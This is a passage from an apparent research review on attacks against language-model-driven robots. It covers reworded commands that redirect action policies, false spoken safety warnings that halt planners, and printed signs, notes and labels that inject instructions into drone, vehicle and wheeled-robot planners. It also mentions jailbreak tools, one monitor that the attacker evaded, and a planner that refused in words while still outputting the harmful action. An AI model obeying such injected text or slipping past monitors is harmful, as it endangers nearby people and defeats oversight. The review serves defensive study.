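A paraphrase test measures the average effect of rewording, but an attacker looks for the wording with the worst effect. Puthumanaillam and colleagues studied altered commands that a reader would still take for the original task but that lead the robot to complete a different one. The altered command could not mention the attacker's goal or contain any correction or override. It was set before the robot started and did not change during the run, and the policy, robot and scene were left unchanged.

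They counted a success only if the final scene matched the attacker's goal and the original task had failed. They also excluded cases in which the policy could not do both tasks when told plainly. These are the averages over the four LIBERO groups:

| Policy | Success with normal command | Attack success rate | Typical number of character edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 91.8% | 3.7 |
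| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 93.4% | 3.1 |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 97.5% | 2.6 |
| Octo | 75.1% | 88.6% | 4.2 |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 96.8% | 2.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.9% | 3.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 95.6% | 2.4 |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 82.8% | 5.4 |

Skill at the normal task gave little protection against altered commands. A good paraphrase score is also weak evidence of security. In the Goal group, π0.5 lost only 7.2 points to ordinary rewording, but deliberately chosen alterations redirected it in 97.9% of eligible cases.

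These rates do not measure how often a random error in a command would send the mug to the wrong place. The attacker in this study could try commands on the same policy in the same scene, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that the results may therefore overstate what is possible against a locked-down robot.

The effect also appeared on hardware. The researchers trained π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1 on 20 tabletop manipulation tasks with an SO-100, a small robot arm, using 50 demonstrations per task for each model. They ran 15 trials of each task with each type of command. The policies performed the tasks reliably with the original wording, but their success rates fell sharply with the altered wording. The objects' positions varied slightly between trials, so the effect did not depend on one exact arrangement. The experiment did not include mobile robots, which may behave differently.

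The researchers traced the cause inside π0.5 to its internal representation of the destination. Restoring the normal values of that representation removed the pull towards the attacker's goal, while restoring those for ordinary words had little effect. The altered command also kept steering the robot towards that goal from the new positions it reached, so the error was not limited to a single bad action at the start.

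Spelling correction alone reduced the attack success rate against π0.5 on Goal from 95.1% to 31.8%. Replacing each incoming command with the nearest entry on a list of known tasks reduced it to 7.4%, and the policy kept 94.2% of its normal success rate. But a fixed list gives up much of the flexibility of free text, and the matching can fail. In tests by Li and colleagues, matching a command to the nearest training sentence failed for a quarter of the restructured sentences in Spatial.

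Some systems already standardise commands to improve everyday reliability. In *Pixel*, the planner selects a skill, and the software sends the policy a fixed instruction for it. In *Cortex* (2026), software between the planner and the policy converts free wording into standard commands and rejects what it cannot convert. Neither method helps if the planner selects the wrong skill.

### When the movement does not follow the plan

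The examples so far involve a policy responding too strongly to the wording of a command, but it may also respond too weakly. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) modified π0.5 so that a planner wrote a series of waypoints, each with a target position, a gripper state and a duration. The policy received one waypoint at a time, along with the camera images and the user's instruction.

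The researchers then erased the target position by replacing it with the arm's current position, and changed nothing else. This policy generates its actions from random noise, so its output varies a little even when its inputs stay the same. Erasing the target changed the actions by only 0.6% of that ordinary variation, while changing the main camera image changed them by 281% of it and changing the instruction by 158%. On LIBERO-Long, the robot succeeded in 91.0% of trials both with and without the targets.

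The likely reason is that the policy could work out where to go from the image and the instruction, which made the plan almost redundant. Its training rewarded correct movements regardless of which input they came from. In the formula given earlier, the policy depended only on the image and the subtask, so it couldn't use the instruction in this way.

Checking a plan therefore does not guarantee that the robot will move safely. Suppose a program confirms that the next waypoint is a safe distance from somebody's hand. If the waypoint has almost no influence on the arm, the arm could still move too close to the hand. For the same reason, an attacker who could change only the waypoint would have little control over the arm. Developers need to measure how much the plan affects the movement before they rely on a check of the plan.

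When Xie and colleagues fed the target into every layer of the network to make the policy follow its plan, the target's influence rose sharply but success fell to 15%. In the training data, the distance to the target is nearly enough to determine the correct movement, and the policy had learned to rely on it and neglect the camera images. They then limited the target's influence to the early part of generating each movement, added noise to the target during training and sometimes withheld it. Success on LIBERO-Long rose to 96.2%. Erasing the targets now lowered it by 7.4 points, to about 89%, so even the improved policy could often finish the task without usable targets.

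The researchers built one system for the experiment, trained each version only once, and ran the erasure tests in simulation. On a real two-armed robot, the improved version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, compared with 46 without the improvement, but this is too few trials to establish a difference. The system's plans were also positions rather than sentences, though the OpenVLA-OFT trials with the wrong object name point to the same weakness in text commands.

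### Which stages absorb a disturbance?

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, disturbed three policies at different stages to see where errors shrink or grow. OpenVLA-OFT goes straight from input to action, while DeepThinkVLA first writes a short plan in words. RD-VLA refines its internal vectors by passing them through the same network layers several times. The table gives their success rates on LIBERO with normal images, images with random noise, and images with small changes calculated from full knowledge of the model.

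| Policy | Normal images | Random noise | Calculated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 89.0% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0% | 92.7% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA | 89.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

Two of the policies absorbed most of the random noise, and RD-VLA amplified it. The amplification barely changed when the number of passes through the loop rose from 8 to 12 (the measured ratio was 1.005). If each pass multiplied the error, much as α does in the tracking bound, the amplification should have doubled. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the image-processing stage and in the state that the loop settles on, so running fewer passes would not fix it.

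DeepThinkVLA's written plan had a fairly small effect on its performance. Replacing the object named in the plan with another lowered task success by only about 8 points, and switching off the written reasoning made no detectable difference to the model's resistance to image noise. A monitor can check whether the plan matches the robot's actions, but the detection score of the researchers' monitor fell from a near-perfect 0.996 to 0.493, about the same as guessing (0.5), once the attacker adapted to it.

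None of the three policies could tolerate large errors in their actions. With moderate noise added to the output, each policy still succeeded in at least 76% of trials, but at five times that level none exceeded 9%. Guo and colleagues likewise found that disturbing actions did more harm than disturbing images, instructions or surroundings. Noise of 2.5% of the maximum allowable value reduced the success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to 52.4%, and noise of 5% reduced it to zero. An error introduced after the policy outputs an action can be detected only from the next observation, after the arm has moved.

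Trinh and colleagues tested one model of each type, and the models also differ in size and training, so the results do not show that all looping designs are fragile. When the robot started from an unusual position instead, the performance of all three policies fell by similar amounts. All of these tests were in simulation.

### Outdated subtasks

When the planner and the policy run separately, the policy can act on an outdated subtask. In *τ0-VLA*, a background program stores the latest subtask where the policy can read it. The planner refreshes it about once a second, while the policy runs at about 30 steps a second. If the planner is slow or fails, the policy continues with the old subtask, so the arm may keep reaching for the blue mug after somebody has picked it up. The result is the same whether the planner is overloaded or an attacker is blocking its connection.

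Waiting for a fresh plan avoids this but leaves the robot idle. In the first version of Xie and colleagues' two-armed robot, a complete request took 1,266 milliseconds and produced about half a second of movement, so the arms moved 29% of the time. Generating each waypoint all at once instead of piece by piece cut planning time from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds, and the arms then moved 66% of the time. Faster planning also means the plan is less out of date when the robot acts on it.

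*Acting While Understanding* (2026) reports that a policy's success rate on LIBERO-Long fell from 92.0% to 85.2% when it reused outdated internal vectors from its vision-language part. Training the policy to expect delays and giving it a record of its recent actions brought the rate back up to 91.2%. Those vectors are not text subtasks, so an outdated sentence could lower the success rate by more or less.

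A check between the planner and the action policy can leave the robot following an old command. The software in *Cortex* rejects a new command if it matches no standard command or if the planner is switching back and forth too quickly. The robot then continues with the previous command. This prevents jerky movement, but rejecting a command does not stop the robot. If no acceptable change arrives within a set time, the robot makes a slow, small corrective or reset movement.

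*MotorMind* (2026) uses a background monitor to compare new images with the current subtask. If the robot has grasped the wrong object, the controller finishes the current action, stops, and discards the commands still waiting, so a queued instruction to put the object down never runs. Because the robot doesn't stop mid-action, it may stop too late to avoid hitting a hand in its path.

Another approach is to estimate when a plan has become too old. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) combines four weighted terms into a staleness score and requests a new plan when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces how long the robot acts on an outdated view of the scene, but makes it replan, and perhaps wait, after harmless changes.

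## What changes when commands come by voice or through another person?

A speech recogniser can transcribe a command incorrectly, and a person who relays one may mishear it, misjudge the scene or believe a false report. Either way, the command can change before the robot checks it.

### What a transcript leaves out

If somebody calls "put that down" across the kitchen, the transcript contains only those three words. It does not show who spoke, where the voice came from, whether the speaker sounded calm or frightened, or whether they were addressing the robot. The speech recogniser may also have been unsure of a word, but unless the software passes on a confidence score, the planner receives that word in the same form as any other.

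*VLAS* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a robot's success depends on knowing who is speaking. The simulated tasks included requests such as "pick up my cup", which require the robot to know whose cup to fetch. An action policy that received only the text succeeded in 19.2% of trials. The VLAS policy, which takes speech directly and uses the voice to look up stored facts about the speaker, succeeded in 86.5%. Without the lookup, it succeeded in only 16.0%, although it still received the raw speech. The text-based policy reached 82.0% with the same lookup. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing who was speaking, and software can attach that information to a transcript.

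Recognising a voice does not settle what the speaker may order. In their survey of audio agents, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, separate the speaker's identity from the intended listener and from the authority to request an action. Write x for the sound, c for the situation and u for the requested operation. The system estimates the speaker ŝ and the intended listener d̂, and a permission rule P then returns 1 for yes or 0 for no:

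(ŝ, d̂) = G(x, c)

â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

A security failure occurs when â is 1 but the rule would have returned 0 for the true speaker and listener. For example, a robot might mistake a line in a television drama for its owner's order. A bare transcript contains the request u but not the estimates of who spoke and to whom, so later components cannot apply the rule unless the software adds those estimates. Recordings and synthetic speech can also make the estimates wrong by imitating a voice.

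### Which transcription errors change the action?

Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, tested the speech recogniser of a robot-arm system with three speakers and 30 commands. Mean word accuracy was 97.9%. With so few speakers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 91.9% to 100%.

Accuracy looks lower when measured by whole commands rather than single words. The published table covers 29 of the 30 commands, or 87 utterances, and 10 of these, about one in nine, have at least one word wrong. The printed averages work out exactly if the missing command was recognised perfectly for two speakers and failed completely for the third. The recogniser made no mistakes on the shortest commands, including "stop".

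These errors add up over a long task. Zhao and colleagues tested a policy in simulation on sequences of five subtasks, giving it the commands first as correct text and then as transcripts of synthetic speech. With transcripts, success on the first subtask fell from 95.5% to 88.7%, and the share of sequences completed fell from 58.2% to 40.2%.

How much harm a misheard word does depends heavily on which word it is. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, made single edits to 210 spoken requests for software agents that call tools. Changing a function word such as "the" reduced the share of correct calls by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 21.9 points for a number and 25.7 for a negation. Of the 216 calls the edits spoiled, nearly half had a wrong value and only 2.8% were malformed. These agents did not control robots, but a robot call with the wrong angle or object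 would also pass a format check.

A planner can sometimes recover the meaning of a misheard command from context. *RealWebAssist* (2025), a test of web agents, reports that background noise raised the word error rate from 1.4% to 28.1% but lowered task success by only 1.9 points, from 8.4% to 6.5%. However, the agent rarely succeeded even without the noise, so that drop amounts to more than a fifth of its successes.

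### Removing the transcript

*Audio-Language-Action Models with Direct Speech Conditioning for Robotic Manipulation* (Nan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Speech-π0.5, which sends speech to the action policy without turning it into text. The encoder from Whisper, the speech recognition model, converts a recording into 1,500 vectors. A trained network compresses these into 32, which the policy receives in place of a written command.

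The robot's first action came after 109 milliseconds, compared with 324 for a version that used a transcript. Transcription took 217 milliseconds. But the robot succeeded less often, at 89.2% on LIBERO-Spatial and 86.0% on LIBERO-Object, compared with 95.6% and 95.0% with text. With unfamiliar accents, its success rates were 85.4% and 84.8%. All the tests used synthetic voices and simulated robots. The paper calls its text baseline an "oracle", so the baseline's success rates may reflect correct text rather than Whisper's actual transcripts.

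VLAS had the opposite result. It completed 54.6% of the five-part sequences from speech, compared with 40.2% for the policy that relied on transcripts. VLAS was trained on spoken robot commands, while the other policy's transcripts came from a general speech recogniser. Some of VLAS's advantage may therefore come from familiarity with the vocabulary, which a recogniser could also learn.

Direct speech input can also lose exact words. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a speech model that often recovered the intent of noisy requests that a recogniser had garbled. But in one case it identified the right kind of request and replaced "rap" with "rock". A robot with this fault might correctly identify a request to fetch a mug but bring the wrong one.

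The main security drawback is the loss of readable text. Like other learned vectors, the 32 vectors are unreadable, so a guard that classifies written instructions has no input, and spelling correction and command matching cannot work. After an accident, the log would contain the recording but not the policy's interpretation of it.

Developers could run a speech recogniser alongside the policy to produce text for checks and logs. That text might not match how the policy interpreted the speech. If the robot had to wait for the transcript before moving, it would lose about half of the time saved, even before the check began.

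### False warnings that stop a robot

Attacks on voice systems are older than robots with language-model planners. DolphinAttack (2017) used ultrasound to give voice assistants commands that people could not hear. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered recordings to control what a speech recogniser transcribed. In 2023 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues used sounds and images to inject instructions into multimodal language models. According to the audio survey by Wang and colleagues, few studies follow an attack from speech to a physical action.

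*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) examines an attack that adds a short, false safety warning to the transcript of nearby speech. The robot stops because it is supposed to respond to warnings, so the attacker does not need a jailbreak.

The researchers tested Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B as planners for a simulated home robot. For each decision, the model received a generated picture of a room, the current task, the conversation so far and the audio transcript. It then chose one of 25 functions, such as picking something up, stopping or alerting a person.

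A hard stop means that the model halted the robot. Disruption is a wider measure that also includes needless alerts and responses in which the model only acknowledges the warning instead of continuing the task. The table shows averages across the four models for the five most effective warnings. The first of the seven prompts is the ordinary one, with no defence.

| Rule added to the prompt | Hard stops | Any disruption |
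|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Be cautious and alert the operator, but do not stop | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Ignore all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for several consistent warnings | 9.1% | 40.9% |

The rule about registered voices achieved little because the model received only text and could not check who was speaking. Other rules prevented many hard stops but still left the robot distracted. With a prompt to ignore audio, Qwen stopped in 10% of attack trials and acknowledged the warning in most of the rest, for a total disruption rate of 98%.

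That 98% overstates the effect of the attack, since it is only 31.5 points above Qwen's disruption rate without a false warning. The measure also counts every alert as a failure, even under the rule that requires the model to alert the operator. A brief acknowledgement takes up one decision, which is much less serious than a robot that stays frozen.

The rule to ignore audio had a worse drawback, since under it all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano to only 0.6%. A false warning can have exactly the same words as a true one, so a rule based only on the text cannot tell them apart. A camera helps when the hazard is in view, but it cannot confirm a fault inside a motor. Steinberg and Gal conclude that every prompt defence that made the attack less effective also weakened the response to real hazards, though they give detailed hazard figures only for the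 rule to ignore audio.

They also compared three ways of routing speech to the model. In the first, the operator's words and background speech share one transcript. In the second, labels mark the operator as verified and the other voice as unknown. In the third, the operator types commands and only background speech enters the transcript. Across all warnings and prompts, hard-stop rates for the four models were 6.7–12.2% with a shared transcript, 4.9–14.0% with labels and 2.2–3.9% with typed commands. Labels more than halved InternVL's rate but slightly raised Gemini's and Qwen's.

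Typed commands look like the best option, but the paper describes that condition inconsistently. One passage puts the false warning in the audio transcript and another puts it in the operator's typed message, so the result does not clearly show how much a separate channel for the operator helps.

The attack was more effective in four-turn conversations. Without a defence, models stopped in 24.2% to 87.0% of the turns that contained a false warning. Different warnings also stopped the robot more often than the same warning repeated, perhaps because the models treated them as independent evidence. A defence that counts warnings therefore needs to check whether they came from separate sources.

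Removing Qwen's safety training barely changed its hard-stop rate, which went from 13.8% to 14.5%. This suggests that hard stops come from a more general tendency to follow instructions, at least in that model.

These experiments tested only decisions, and no motors moved. The researchers inserted the warnings as text, without using a loudspeaker, microphone or speech recogniser. They recommend hardware interlocks, separate safety classifiers and checking voices before transcription, but did not test these measures.

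### People who relay, approve or correct commands

The clearest real example of a wrong human answer involves a driverless car. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The US transport safety board (NTSB) describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), but has not yet determined the probable cause.

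The car had stopped correctly, and a one-word answer from a human assistant set it moving again. Like a transcript, the answer included no reason and no indication of how sure the assistant was. Before an irreversible or dangerous action, a system could ask for a second answer if the first contradicts its sensor data.

Wrong answers from remote assistants explain only part of Waymo's problem with school buses. The NTSB's preliminary report describes such an answer in only one incident. Austin school officials reported at least 19 violations, and the violations continued after a software update, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. In November the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

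Someone who approves a robot's plans may also trust the robot too much. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people videos in which a healthcare robot told its user to take medicine at four o'clock, but the user remembered five o'clock. Of the 166 participants who chose one of these times, 68% chose the robot's.

When the robot explained where its information came from, 35% of participants thought somebody had changed its records, compared with 5% when it gave no explanation. But the explanation had no detectable effect on which time they chose. People often followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference. Following it was not necessarily a mistake, since memory can fail and the scenario did not give the correct time. The participants were also only imagining the decision and had no real medicine to take.

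*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that explanations helped people judge whether a language model's plans were correct but barely changed their trust. Letting the model refine its plan showed some potential to raise trust but did not improve people's judgement. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that approvers are catching errors.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. Novices intervened earlier than more experienced users, who gave the robot longer to solve problems on its own. Waiting may be sensible when a robot is stuck in a tunnel but dangerous when its gripper is closing on a hand. Only five participants were in the most experienced group, and the study measured help with navigation, not emergency stops.

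Indirect views of the scene and delayed feedback further handicap remote operators, according to *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a review of remotely operated ground robots. The review suggests stricter confirmation of high-risk actions when an operator's judgement is impaired. But an operator who approves dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

Some systems ask for help only when the planner is uncertain. KnowNo lets the robot proceed if its statistical method leaves one plausible action, and asks a person if several remain. This interrupts people less often, but the robot may not ask for help when the planner is confident in a wrong action. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) notes that robots cannot detect some misunderstandings and recognition errors on their own. Its button lets people make the robot replan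 without composing another sentence.

There is little direct evidence on people who relay commands to learned action policies. The closest test in the work described here is the Hi Robot comparison in which an expert typed the commands. That expert knew the system, could judge the task directly and had no reason to deceive the system. None of these studies measured how often an ordinary person changes a command when relaying it, or how often an attacker can deceive that person.

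Authentication is particularly weak when the person relaying a command has been deceived. Suppose a caller persuades a receptionist that a hospital robot should take a trolley to another ward. If the receptionist enters the command, the robot receives it from a real employee with a valid login. A record that names both the caller and the receptionist would at least show where the request began.

### Should "stop" bypass the planner?

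Sangchai and colleagues' software halts their robot arm when the recogniser detects the word "stop", without going through the planner. The average delay during movement was 1.41 seconds. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 35 centimetres in that time, so the spoken stop is useful but too slow to protect a hand already close to the gripper.

This stop still depends on the speech recogniser, so a missed word or a failed transcription service could keep it from working. A physical button that acts directly on the motor controller avoids both risks, but somebody has to be able to reach it. Remote operators can also have a separate stop control. The interface that Jiang and colleagues used includes an emergency-stop panel, although their experiment did not test it.

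A separate stop would also ease the trade-off that Steinberg and Gal found. Developers could make the planner less likely to act on unidentified audio, and a person could still halt the robot. The planner would still need to respond to other warnings, such as a report of smoke in the next room, which may call for an action other than stopping.

The robot should check whether a speaker has authority before obeying most commands, but it should let anyone stop it. If a stop required voice authentication, the robot would ignore a visitor who saw a child's hand near the gripper and told the arm to stop. A prankster could also stop the robot, but in many homes an occasional needless interruption does less harm than ignoring a real emergency. In a hospital, where a patient may be waiting for medicine, it is less clear which harm is greater.

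Restarting a robot should have a stricter rule than stopping it. Sangchai and colleagues' robot arm resumes when a user says "okay", a word common in conversation. Requiring an identified operator to restart the robot would not delay a genuine stop, but it would prolong a false one.

The stop also has to cancel the current action and clear the queue, because blocking new commands does not halt the robot. Cutting power can be unsafe, for example if the robot is holding a hot pan or supporting a person, so designers have to decide in advance how the robot should halt safely during each task.

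The case for a separate stop rests more on this reasoning than on experiments. Sangchai and colleagues measured the delay on one system, and they report no trials of the stop with false warnings, heavy background noise or a lost connection.

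## Can instructions in the robot's surroundings reach its motors?

In simulation, a sign on a roof has changed where a drone landed. There is less evidence from physical robots. Researchers have photographed printed signs with a real vehicle's camera and found that the planner's answer changed. Others have typed false information into a planner and watched a humanoid walk the wrong way. None of these studies measured whether a hostile sign in view of a physical robot's own camera changed how the robot moved.

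### From a sign to a wheel command

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to take a parcel to room 12. Nobody is attacking the robot, but a sign in the corridor reads "Visitors please keep left".

1. The camera takes a picture of the corridor.
2. Text-recognition software turns the sign into a string of characters.
3. A program adds the string to the planner's prompt, next to the task and a note that the corridor is clear.
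4. The planner chooses an action from a list, such as "go straight" or "bear left".
5. Another program converts the action into a forward speed and a turning rate, which the motor controller applies to the wheels.

If the planner chooses "bear left" because of the sign, the sign's words change at step 4 from data about the corridor into an instruction within the planner's own command. The two numbers at step 5 then look the same as if the robot were steering round a chair, so a check on them can limit the speed but cannot detect that a sign caused the turn.

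Many planners are vision-language models that read text directly from the image. Steps 2 and 3 then take place inside the model, so there is no separate string for a filter to inspect.

### Why a planner may obey what it reads

A language model receives the task and the scene description in one prompt. Labels can mark each part, but no fixed rule stops text in one part from overriding the other. The model relies only on learned tendencies to determine which text to follow.

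In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) measured how well one model distinguishes orders from observations. Their simulated kitchen robot used GPT-4o-mini and had to put food in a fridge. They added a hostile instruction either to the task or to the list of things the robot had observed, and ran each condition five times. When the instruction was plainly worded, the robot attempted half of the attacker's actions if the instruction was in the task, but only a fifth if it was among the observations. With more persuasive wording, the difference mostly disappeared. The model therefore distinguished orders from observations to some extent, but not reliably.

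The actions were simulated. The researchers inserted the text directly rather than through a camera, so they regard their rates as an upper bound on what a real sign could achieve.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed a printed note on the table in a robot arm's workspace, photographed the scene from above and asked a model to plan a simple job, such as putting a fruit in the blue basket. They ran 5,670 trials with three models, three table arrangements, three versions of the command and 21 notes, one of them a harmless greeting. The attacker's outcome appeared in the model's plan in 27.0% of attack trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The experiment ended with the written plan, and the arm never moved.

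Neither the greeting nor the notes that only labelled a place ever produced the attacker's outcome, so the models did not follow all the text they could see. In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's stated reasons mentioned the note. The required format put these reasons after the choice, so they may justify it rather than explain what caused it. They do show that the model had read the note and had not simply mistaken one basket for another.

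Attacks succeeded more often when the operator's command was more detailed. When the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, the attack success rate was 31.8% for GPT-4o and 41.2% for Gemini, compared with 19.2% and 21.3% for the shortest command. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives a hostile note something to replace.

Their own figures suggest that better judgement contributed to Qwen's low rate, although they attribute it to overlooking the notes instead. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks, or about 345 trials, and obeyed it in 90 trials. It therefore obeyed about 21% of the time when its reasons mentioned the note, compared with about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. The gap is wide, though these shares are approximate because a keyword search sorted the explanations.

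### Earlier attacks came through the user

The first research on attacking robots with language-model planners tested inputs other than instructions in the robot's surroundings. In February 2024, Wu, Xian and colleagues reworded the instructions given to three manipulation systems and altered their input images, for example by blurring or rotating them (*On the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*). Task success fell by an average of 21.2% with reworded instructions and 30.2% with altered images. This shows that the systems were fragile, but not that an attacker could choose what they did.

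*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied jailbreaks by testing harmful spoken requests to robot-arm planners digitally, in simulators, and on a real arm. Sometimes the planner refused in words but still output the harmful action.

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, October 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, which automates jailbreaks. It often reached a 100% success rate against a self-driving model, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog. The latter two were physical robots, but the self-driving model planned from recorded video clips, so that part of the study measured only text output.

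Jailbreaks written for chatbots often failed on robots. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* explains that the resulting plans contained logical errors or called functions the robot did not have. BadRobot and RoboPAIR overcame this problem, but their attackers still had to give the robot a request.

Later work removed that requirement by putting the text in the scene. For example, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, overlaid instructions on images of simulated rooms. They reported success rates from 21% for Claude 3.5 to 75% for Qwen3-VL, as judged by another language model.

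### Signs for drones and vehicles

In October 2025, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested hostile signs in four settings:

- a drone choosing between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing;
- DriveLM, a driving system that answers questions about its camera images before it chooses an action;
- CloudTrack, a drone tracker that asks a model whether a car matches a description;
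- a small real vehicle with another vehicle blocking its way.

The models were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with downloadable weights. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows give results on images that the researchers had not used when designing the signs.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
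|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Car tracking | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

(The paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 95.5% for car tracking, but the highest figure in its main results is 92.5%.)

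Even without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time in the driving test, so the sign added only about 18 points. GPT-4o rarely made such mistakes without a sign but was more vulnerable than InternVL in every setting. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If so, improving a robot's ability to read could make it easier to mislead.

Every figure in the table measures the model's text output. For the real-vehicle test, the researchers printed the signs, placed them in the scene and photographed them with the vehicle's camera in different positions and lighting. They recorded whether the model answered that the vehicle should proceed or stop. A wrong answer could have sent the vehicle into the obstacle, but the rates do not count collisions. The test does show that the signs still worked when printed, in poor light and with camera distortion.

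GPT-4o's explanations resemble those in the fruit-sorting study. One mentions the vehicle ahead and says that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cites the sign as evidence that moving is safe.

The researchers also measured simulated motion in one experiment, in which a drone in the AirSim flight simulator had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign, it landed on the debris in 92% of runs, even though its height, viewing angle and lighting kept changing. Of the experiments in these studies, this one follows the path from image to movement most completely, but it covers only one task in one virtual city.

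The attackers in these tests knew the prompt that the robot's model received, could query the model beforehand and used an automated search to design each sign. In the researchers' examples, a driving system still braked for pedestrians when shown some simpler signs. The high rates therefore apply to prepared attackers and are not a good estimate for misleading signs in general.

For comparison, the researchers also tried a computed pattern without readable words in the landing task. A pattern covering 5.5% of the image produced the attacker's answer only 10% of the time, and one covering 64% did so 40% of the time. They ran this test on a third model, LLaVA, so the results are not directly comparable with those for readable text, but they suggest that much of the text attack's success depends on the meaning of the words.

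### From text to wheel commands in ROS 2

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, June 2026) traced hostile text as far as the command to the wheels in a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot running ROS 2. The robot's software reads a label on an object and passes the text to a language model, which chooses one of two zones. A simple program then turns the choice into a velocity command.

Five models each received a normal label and three hostile ones, with 100 runs per label. An attack succeeded if the robot's velocity command was for the wrong zone. Every model followed the normal label in all 100 runs.

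| Model | Parameters | Hostile text 1 | Hostile text 2 | Hostile text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion, about 13 billion active at a time | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Model size did not predict resistance to the hostile texts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama and the smallest model followed all three texts every time, while two models in between resisted one text completely. But there was only one model of each size, and the models also differed in family, safety training and, in DeepSeek's case, hosting service. Dorzhiev therefore concludes only that size alone does not protect a model, and suspects that training matters more.

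After five runs, DeepSeek appeared to follow the third text every time, but over all 100 runs it did so only 61% of the time. Another 15% of runs timed out and counted as failed attacks. Among the runs that produced an answer, the rate was about 72%.

However, more runs do not make up for testing only three texts. The models ran at a setting that removes most randomness, so the repetitions show how consistently each model reacted to those texts but give little evidence of how it would react to others.

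The design also limits what the experiment can show about whether a planner treats what it observes as an order. The robot's normal instruction came from the label too, so the planner was supposed to obey text in its surroundings. The test shows which of two conflicting instructions the planner followed. The fruit-sorting study is a better test of whether a sign can override an order, because the operator's command arrived separately.

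Dorzhiev then examined three ways for hostile content to enter, and measured something different for each.

The camera-image test used five computer-generated images of text, one normal and four hostile, including a blurred one. The text-recognition software recovered the content of all five, and a filter let the normal text through and blocked the rest. The test did not measure robot movement.

**Speech.** A speech generator produced each hostile instruction as a recording, and Whisper transcribed it once. DeepSeek then received the same transcript 30 times. The robot's velocity command was the attacker's choice in all 30 runs for two of the recordings and in 29 for the third, where the remaining run timed out. That third transcript had a word error rate of 91.7%, yet the model still recovered its meaning. No loudspeaker or microphone was involved, so the test does not show whether speech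 in a noisy room would work. (The false spoken warnings described earlier enter by the same route.)

**Range-sensor readings.** A laser scanner measures the distance to nearby objects, and a program summarises its readings as text for the planner. Dorzhiev replaced the real readings with invented ones. In all 90 runs, 30 for each of three false scenes, the robot turned or stopped as the attacker intended. The planner reacted to false facts in the text, which contained no hostile instruction.

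### If the attacker could drive the wheels anyway

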